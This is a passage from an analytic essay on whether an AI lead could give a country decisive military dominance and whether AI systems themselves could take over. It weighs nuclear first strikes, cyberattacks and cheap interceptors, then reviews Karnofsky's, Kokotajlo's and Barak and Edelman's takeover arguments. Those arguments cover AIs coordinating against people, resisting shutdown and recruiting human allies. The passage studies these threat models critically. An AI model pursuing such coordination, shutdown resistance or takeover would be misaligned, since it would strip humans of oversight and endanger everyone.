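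The leader then has to build the weapons and train people to use them. Suppose that takes five years for both sides. If the leader works ten times as fast as its rival, it would have its designs after 2.8 years and its weapons after 7.8. Those weapons would still be 25 years ahead of the rival's, because the rival also needs five years to get new designs to its forces. But the rival would have nearly eight years to notice, steal the designs or prepare a defence. The delay could be much longer for an army that is slow to change. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it.

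These calculations all assume that the rival has no comparable AI. If the rival gets the same speed-up d years later, the leader's advantage stops growing once it reaches (s − 1) × d years. Current delays are short. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best model anyone could download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

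If research went ten times as fast, a three-month head start would put the leader just over two years ahead in weapons technology, and a seven-month head start would put it about five years ahead. To get 25 years ahead with a seven-month head start, the leader would have to do research about 44 times as fast as before, which seems out of reach for any field that depends on physical tests.

The gap between countries may be larger than these comparisons show, because they leave out the stronger models that laboratories keep for their own use. A rival with an equally good model but far fewer chips also can't run as many copies, so its research may speed up less. If the leader's research ran at ten times the old pace and the rival's at five times, the lead would grow each year by five years of progress at the old pace, reaching 25 years' worth in about five years. But a theft could end most of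 the lead in a day, and Aschenbrenner warns that security at American laboratories is so weak that China could steal the best models.

### Would rivals wait?

A country that saw a rival gaining such a lead might attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this, and argue that the threat of attack already deters any bid for a monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A country could begin by spying on a rival's AI project, then secretly tamper with its training data or chips. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centre.

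They also think defending data centres is impractical. No one can currently protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and still leave it exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. On this view, a country can't quietly turn a small AI lead into domination, because the attempt would alarm its rivals long before it succeeded.

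A rival might fail to stop the leading country because it doesn't recognise the right moment to act. Pruet and colleagues compare two cases. If a small lead in AI could suddenly become decisive, the country behind has a strong reason to attack early. If the benefits grow gradually, it has little reason to attack, since it would suffer more from a war than from waiting. Development without recursive self-improvement looks more like the gradual case. Rivals would then be less likely to attack, but one of them might fall far behind without ever reaching a point where sabotage seemed worth the risk.

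A rival might also attack because of a mistake. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A false report that an enemy was about to neutralise their nuclear weapons could be as dangerous as a true one.

### Disarming a nuclear power

The main obstacle to domination is a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways an attacker could remove it: destroy all the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or shoot down whatever the rival fires back.

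An attacker has to find the weapons before it can destroy them. Submarines are the hardest to find, because radar hardly penetrates seawater and the ocean is full of noise. Submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks that move between tunnels and other hiding places. AI is better suited to finding the trucks than the submarines, since the United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine. But the defender can respond cheaply by hanging nets over roads, deploying dummy trucks or driving faster.

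The attack also has to succeed almost completely, because a single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 targets and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the failures are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of complete success, the attacker needs a 99.99% chance of destroying each target.

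A country planning a first strike could not rehearse it. AlphaZero could learn from millions of practice games, but the country would have only simulations, built on what it knew about forces that its rival tries hard to hide. Fearon argues that a better computer may produce a more detailed estimate of the chance of success, but nobody would have real cases to check it against.

The number of surviving warheads an attacker could tolerate is partly a political question. Many academics think that losing even a few cities would make victory meaningless. US policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty, so a strike that destroyed 95% of an arsenal could make American threats more believable. Such a strike would still be a desperate gamble and would fall far short of complete domination.

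### Could an attacker cut the lines of command?

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten a rival's nuclear command networks. When AI looks for software flaws, it can check its own success, at least on a copy of the target, and many instances can search at once. An attack that only briefly delayed the rival's response would still give the attacker more time to find and destroy the rival's missiles.

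Nuclear command systems have substantial defences. The American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, too deep for a direct nuclear hit to destroy. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government no longer exists. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to set off retaliation if its leaders were dead.

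An attacker who entered such a network would have to stay hidden until the strike, and couldn't test the attack on the real system without risking a war. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that there is no reliable way past an air gap, which keeps a computer off all outside networks. Air gaps have failed before, though. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. A superhuman hacker might well find a way into part of a nuclear command system, but getting into enough of it, with enough confidence to start a nuclear war, is much harder.

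### Cheaper satellites and interceptors

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), the most detailed reply to the case for deterrence, argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. If AI did most of the engineering, a country could afford thousands of radar satellites to look for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface. Laser satellites could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived the strike.

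Missile defence has usually favoured the attacker because interceptors cost more than missiles. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. A country with both good interceptors and a first-strike force would no longer need to destroy every enemy weapon on the ground.

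However, that example requires costs to fall a hundredfold, while Pimpale predicts a fall of about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. The accounts Pimpale cites from two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, suggest that even tenfold is ambitious. Research and administration made up roughly half to two-thirds of their spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. The rest of the fall would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this, since a device that helps a satellite find its orientation can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

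A rich country could still win the contest at equal prices by outspending its rival. But the rival would see thousands of satellites being launched and would have years to respond. It could build more missiles and decoys, or bypass missile defences with other weapons. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon suggests that a threatened country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory. He also passes on a colleague's idea that Russia could move missile submarines into Lake Baikal, where foreign navies can't follow.

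A breakthrough in analysing data that a country already collects would be more dangerous, because nothing visible would change. Winter-Levy accepts that one side could then, for a time, find the other's forces without the other knowing. Something like this happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines better than people usually realise, though never well enough to be sure of destroying them all.

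### The limits of skill and speed in battle

In a non-nuclear war, superior intelligence should help a great deal, but it can't remove uncertainty about what an opponent will do. If a defender chooses at random among four equally good positions, even the best possible forecaster has only a 25% chance of guessing the right one. Weisiger argues that armies already behave somewhat like this, because predictable ones lose. Germany's plan for conquering France in 1940 was brilliant, but it would have failed if the Allies had moved their forces to the Ardennes in time. An AI general might have found the same plan, but it would have faced the same risk.

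In chess, both sides see the whole board, and a strong engine can win without one of its pieces partly because it calculates so far ahead. Pruet and colleagues think something similar could happen in military logistics. A side that can plan only six steps ahead will choose a move that looks good for five steps but leads to disaster at the eighth. A small improvement in planning could therefore suddenly open up many new options. This is plausible for moving supplies, where distances and quantities are known, but less so for predicting what a frightened commander will do.

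Faster decisions have limits too. AI-controlled drones might overwhelm a position before its defenders could react, but in Ukraine each new use of drones has led to countermeasures such as jamming and nets. Modern weapons also destroy equipment so quickly that both sides constantly have to replace it. Weisiger concludes that the supply of new machines would limit even an army with excellent AI. A country with automated factories might overcome this limit, which makes manufacturing at least as important as tactics.

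Weisiger's argument is strongest for wars between advanced armies. It is much weaker when one side has old equipment and poor training, as Iraq did when it was badly defeated. An AI lead could make such one-sided wars possible against many more countries.

### When does an early lead last?

In Sytsma's model, a short head start could turn into a lasting economic lead. The model has two groups of countries, which differ in the quality of their AI, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. A lead in any of these tends to fade as technology spreads. But wider use also provides experience that improves the AI, and better AI encourages wider use.

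Let a be the strength of the first effect and b the strength of the second. Let f and g be the rates at which the leads in quality and use would otherwise fade. If chips are plentiful and investment responds quickly, the gap grows even without self-improving AI when

a × b > f × g

If both leads fade at 0.2 a year, for example, f × g is 0.04. The gap then grows if a and b are both 0.3, since a × b is 0.09, and shrinks if they are both 0.1, since a × b is 0.01. When chips are scarce, investment can create a similar loop, with the leader spending its extra income on more hardware.

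Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen settings and head starts of 3 to 24 months. In about half the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Of those runs, 96% included self-reinforcing AI progress.

The remaining 4%, or 82 runs, are the ones relevant to a world without recursive self-improvement. Given the range from which Sytsma drew the settings, about 1,500 of the 4,000 runs should have lacked self-reinforcing progress. Only around 5% of these reached the hundredfold gap, compared with nearly 80% of the others. The 82 runs also tended to take longer to reach it, which would give the follower more time to respond.

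These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, and nobody knows the right values, so they aren't forecasts. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely. The contrast between the two groups is its most useful result, and suggests that a short lead is much less likely to become permanent if AI does not improve itself. Even a hundredfold gap might not be decisive, since North Korea has held out despite a thousandfold one.

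### Which capabilities would change the balance?

AI could provide a decisive advantage over a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally, even if it thought no more deeply than good human engineers. If tens of thousands of copies made weapons research five times as fast, they could produce a lead like the coalition's over Iraq in the Gulf War in about six years, provided the target got no similar help. The leader would also need factories to build the weapons and a reason to fight.

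Many impressive abilities would make little difference against a nuclear power. A system that forecast elections slightly better than the best people, out-argued every diplomat or planned battles like a great general could win its owner many smaller disputes, but it would not stop the other side from destroying the owner's cities. Proving famous theorems wouldn't either, unless the mathematics broke the codes that protect military orders.

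The balance would change if AI could continuously track nearly all of a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, secretly take control of its command networks, or make interceptors far cheaper than missiles. Partial success at several of these could also be enough. If a first strike left ten warheads and missile defences had a 95% chance of stopping each one, the attacker would have about a 60% chance of avoiding any nuclear damage. At 99.9% per warhead, the chance would be 99%.

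The attacker would also have to know that its systems were this good. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system's conclusion that it had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. Distrust would be reasonable even if the system had an excellent record on other questions, because distinguishing a 1% risk of failure from a 0.01% risk takes hundreds of comparable trials, and there have been none.

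## Could the systems themselves gain a decisive advantage?

AI systems acting against people's wishes would start with no territory, army or legal right to own anything. But they would already be working inside the companies and governments they had to overcome. Estimates of how intelligent they would need to be range from the level of human experts to far above it.

In a book reviewed in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and design new forms of life. The reviewer doubts that it would be so simple. Their guess describes the high end of AI capability, though, and a takeover might require much less.

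### Would human-level systems be enough?

Holden Karnofsky argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that systems no cleverer than people could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everybody. He compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would have good reason to worry even if none of them were geniuses. The argument has five premises:

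1. Each system can do any job that a skilled person could do remotely from a computer.
2. The number of copies is comparable to the human population, or soon will be.
3. Nearly all of them work together against people.
4. They can affect the physical world without having bodies.
5. People can't shut them down in time.

In late 2026, AI did not yet meet the standard of a skilled remote worker. Models had helped prove famous theorems, but Epoch AI judged none of six leading models good enough to employ for its own work. But the premise requires only abilities that people already have, so it is the easiest of the five to imagine coming true.

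A leading developer in 2026 could probably run tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand copies of an AI system, fewer than Karnofsky expected. He expected several hundred million, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and thought they could earn enough to rent hardware for billions more. A hundred thousand fast, tireless copies write about as much reasoning as five million people. That is more people than serve in the US armed forces, but only about a thousandth of the world's working-age population.

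Matching that population would take ten doublings of computing power. Karnofsky also expected a feedback loop in which AI systems find ways to run more copies on the same chips, which is very close to recursive self-improvement. Without that loop, the growth would have to come from human research and new chip factories.

Karnofsky simply assumes that the systems would work together. He uses this assumption to answer the objection that many companies and governments will have AI and will keep each other in check. If the AI systems on every side cooperate against their owners, he says, all that matters is how the total strength of the AIs compares with that of humans.

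He was less sure about this in July 2025, after he had joined Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he guessed that many obstacles to a takeover would involve coordination, for instance between AIs at different companies. He still thought people would be in serious trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons. But if only some were, he thought responsible companies could use their own AIs to detect and counter them.

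There is little evidence about whether AI systems could organise themselves on this scale. In the Navier–Stokes run, people gave OpenAI's 10,000 agents their common goal and passed the best ideas between groups. Copies of one model might share an unwanted goal, just as they share mistakes, because they all had the same training. Models from rival companies have less in common.

AI systems' lack of bodies is an obstacle, but better robots are reducing it. RAND, an American policy research institute, warns that combining human-level general AI with agile, dexterous robots could create serious vulnerabilities, although it expects the benefits of advanced robots to outweigh the risks.

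A RAND team concluded in Scientific American in 2025 that an AI could not wipe out humanity unless it had that objective, controlled key physical systems, had help from people for long enough to succeed, and could keep operating without them. Dominating humanity is easier than wiping it out, because an AI that ruled over living people could have them run the power stations and wouldn't need to survive without them.

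Karnofsky's case is weakest on whether people could switch the systems off. He accepts that being able to do so would make a takeover harder, but thinks a large population of AIs would probably find a way to protect itself. He expects warning signs, but points out that people in civil wars go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of success. This comparison is a good reason to expect little warning, but governments also defeat many uprisings.

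If all five premises held, people would be in great danger from systems no more intelligent than themselves. Most of the doubt is about coordination and shutdown, and neither depends only on how intelligent each system is.

### Could a small force do it?

An attacker may not need large numbers. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) describes three historical campaigns in which a small force defeated far larger powers.

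Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later, he and his allies captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of over 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage at a meeting. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

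All three had better technology, but their enemies could still kill them, and some of Afonso's opponents had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo thinks they also had better strategy and diplomacy, because the Spanish and Portuguese had more experience dealing with unfamiliar peoples. An AI would have no experience of taking over the world, but he suggests that greater intelligence might make up for that.

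In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle and some rivals change sides without a fight. A participant in the discussion compared this to an epidemic. Once each victory adds more strength than it uses up, the size of the conquest depends mainly on how much there is to conquer.

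If Cortés had added 50% to his strength with each victory, he would have gone from 500 men to nearly 100,000 in 13 victories. If he had instead lost 10% of his men in each victory, he would have had about 127 left after 13. A fairly small difference in skill could therefore decide whether an attacker grows or disappears. But even with a 90% chance of winning each time, the chance of 13 victories in a row is only about 25%.

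We should therefore expect many failures, and historical accounts may cover mostly the winners. When someone asked Kokotajlo about failed conquistadors, he guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. He added that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly done the same.

The most common objection is that disease accounts for much of the conquistadors' success. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox arrived after Cortés had begun his campaign, that it also killed his local allies, and that Cortés still had to fight a huge army for the city. Smallpox could still have mattered a lot if it killed leaders and broke up the Aztec chain of command. Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war.

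Disease played no part in Afonso's success, but he wanted to hold ports rather than rule empires. Both campaigns that conquered empires coincided with epidemics, so the comparison is weaker than it would be with three separate examples.

Local allies are another problem for the comparison. Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army in the final assault on Tenochtitlan, with about 1,000 fighting alongside 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors. Readers raised this objection in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a discussion of Bostrom's book. Kokotajlo later replied that an AGI would have local allies too. A takeover might look like a world war between human factions in which one side's AI adviser somehow ends up in charge.

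This is a good reply, because allies could supply the soldiers, factories and territory that an AI lacks. But the AI would then depend on people misjudging it. The Tlaxcalans already had reasons to fight the Aztecs, and they didn't foresee that the Spanish would break their treaties. A faction today could learn from the Tlaxcalans' example and ask other AI systems for advice before joining an alliance.

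Another participant in the same discussion argued that an attacker would need only the right part of the world economy, such as the armies of all the countries in the northern hemisphere. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that AI looks better suited to productive work than to war, which requires large investments in people and equipment. He pointed out that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's armed forces even if it became a thousand times as productive. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant AI company's assets than to lose their own to it.

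Christiano accepted that an AI might do well against a completely unprepared world, but would have been surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible. Karnofsky was less optimistic in 2025, rating humanity's handling of AI as probably close to 0 on a scale of 0 to 10.

### Strategically superhuman agents

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, a more specific warning level than general intelligence or superintelligence. These agents are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. A system could reach this level without being good at everything. For instance, if it couldn't solve a Rubik's Cube, it could pay someone who can.

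One of the proposal's three groups of skills is predicting the world, especially how people and groups will behave. By the summer of 2026, AI systems had roughly matched the best human forecasters, though probably not on the conditional questions a strategist most needs to answer.

Another group is social skills, which include persuasion, manipulation, delegation and building coalitions. AI was more persuasive than debate champions in short typed conversations, but those experiments didn't test whether an AI could hold together an alliance whose members wanted different things. In the Navier–Stokes run, people did much of the delegation.

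The third is planning and gathering resources over several years, and adjusting the plan as circumstances change. The evidence that AI can do this is weaker than for the others. In six-day research projects, agents gave up on promising ideas within hours. These projects are a poor proxy for running a company or a war, but agents that give up early on them seem unlikely to manage either.

Even a system with all three skills would need resources. The essay's definition takes this into account because it is based on what an agent can do in its actual situation, so a brilliant strategist running on a laptop with no money wouldn't meet it.

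That makes the definition more relevant to danger but harder to use as a warning, because a laboratory can measure an agent's forecasts but can't easily measure how much power they would bring in the real world. One reader complained that the standard keeps rising, because groups of humans improve as they get better AI tools. The author accepts this but expects AI systems to be able to use many of the same improvements.

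The essay claims that AI agents pose no existential risk until they are at least as good as humans at strategy. That claim is too strong if Karnofsky is right, because the AI systems he describes could make up for somewhat worse strategy with overwhelming numbers.

### Does intelligence help with long-term strategy?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that superhuman strategy may not offer much of an advantage. They expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields, including software engineering and hacking. But they distinguish work that people can judge when it is finished, such as a program or a bridge design, from strategies that take years to evaluate. They expect AI to be much more useful for engineering than for running a company.

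They reason that the world is harder to predict further ahead. Over a short period, a sophisticated forecast can easily beat a rule of thumb. At a long enough range, both may do equally badly, so extra intelligence no longer helps. A plan that depends on a long chain of moves and replies will probably fail because something unexpected happens.

Long plans are also harder to learn. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of 100-step attempts will avoid dead ends, compared with about one in 23,000 attempts of 1,000 steps. AlphaZero could restart a game from any position, but a system learning to run a company or a country could not go back and try a decision again.

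Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army test scores, on which chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors scored 1.2 above. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, top executives should come from the highest 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

Readers of the LessWrong copy of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* found a flaw in this argument. If becoming an executive also takes charm, ambition and luck, executives will have only moderately high test scores even if intelligence helps at every level.

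As a rough calculation, suppose firms choose the most suitable 0.1% of men, who average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in overall suitability. An average test score 0.85 standard deviations above the mean then implies a modest correlation of about 0.25 between intelligence and suitability. This correlation concerns who gets the job, not how well they do it, and we can't use it to predict what a mind far outside the human range would achieve.

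Edelman conceded that the point about executives might be the weakest in the article. He said good evidence on how much intelligence helps with long-term strategy is very hard to find, and called this a major source of his uncertainty. He also agreed that the argument should change people's estimates of the risk rather than rule out catastrophe.

Another reader pointed out that the argument seems to require people to be close to the best possible strategists already. Experts wrongly believed that the leading awari programs were close to the best possible players, and awari is far simpler than politics.

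The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected to the argument from chaos because the weather varies within limits, while wealth and technology can keep growing for a long time. A strategist can see that money and allies will probably be useful without knowing what will happen in ten years. Barak replied that simple rules capture such trends about as well as complicated ones. Even so, someone who follows a simple rule more skilfully can accumulate more.

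An AI could also make a series of short-term plans, instead of long-term ones, in areas where it has an advantage. The Kalshi trading bot reportedly made its fortune this way, but it ran out of easy bets. This suggests that short-term gains don't necessarily keep growing until the AI gains control.

Results since 2022 partly support Barak and Edelman. AI has made its greatest advances in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work, and has done worse on open-ended research. But Barak and Edelman also wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very limited success outside games and simple settings. It has since contributed to large gains in mathematics and programming.

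They also doubted that intelligence helps much with social manipulation, which they compared to persuading a dog to give up a bone. The persuasion experiments are evidence against this, though they involved only short conversations. None of these results covers strategy over several years, so they don't show whether AI would have a large advantage at it.

### What if people have AI too?

Barak and Edelman think AI should be compared with people who have AI help, rather than, as is usual, with people working without it. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. The human-led firm would have nearly all the same technical abilities, so the AI-led firm would need to be much better at long-term strategy to win.

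The human-led side might also gain allies more easily, because people would trust it more. Edelman adds that deterrence, which helps prevent wars between nuclear powers, could also restrain an AI, as long as it isn't significantly more capable than its human-run rivals. Many people have wanted to rule the world, and he asks why an AI without superhuman long-term planning would be more likely to take over than ambitious people with similar tools.

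The comparison assumes that people's AI tools work for them. If the systems that advise and defend people share the attacker's goals, adding more of them makes the situation worse. People could also rely so heavily on AI advice that they stop making the real decisions, which one reader described as becoming "AI with a human peripheral".

Kokotajlo doesn't think human-controlled AI would necessarily prevent a takeover. He thinks a single AI only slightly better than the others might still succeed in a rapidly changing world. This is possible if early victories bring it new resources, but less plausible if the other systems cooperate against it.

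### The lowest level that would be enough

The table compares the lowest level of ability that would be enough for a takeover under each argument. For Barak and Edelman, it shows what an AI would have to achieve to overcome their objections, though they doubt that one will achieve it.

| Argument | Ability of each system | Numbers or resources | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | About equal to a skilled professional | Comparable to the human population | Nearly all the systems coordinate against people |
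| Kokotajlo | Somewhat better than its opponents at strategy and diplomacy, with somewhat better technology | A tiny share at first | Opponents are divided, and some become allies |
| Strategically superhuman agents | Better than the best groups of humans at strategic action | Enough to carry out its plans | Its goals conflict with human interests, and people fail to limit its power |
| Barak and Edelman | Much better at long-term strategy than people with AI tools | No figure given | People's AI tools remain on their side |

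A simple model of coordination treats each side's strength as the number of its AI systems multiplied by how much each can achieve, leaving out the people themselves. If half the systems turned against people, they could match the other half with equal ability. If only 10% did, each would need to achieve nine times as much as a defending system, while if 90% did, each would need to achieve only a ninth as much.

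The real ratios would differ if attacking were easier than defending, or if people could shut down some of the attackers. But under this model, human-level systems are enough only if a large share of them act together, while a small group needs a much greater advantage or has to win over allies.
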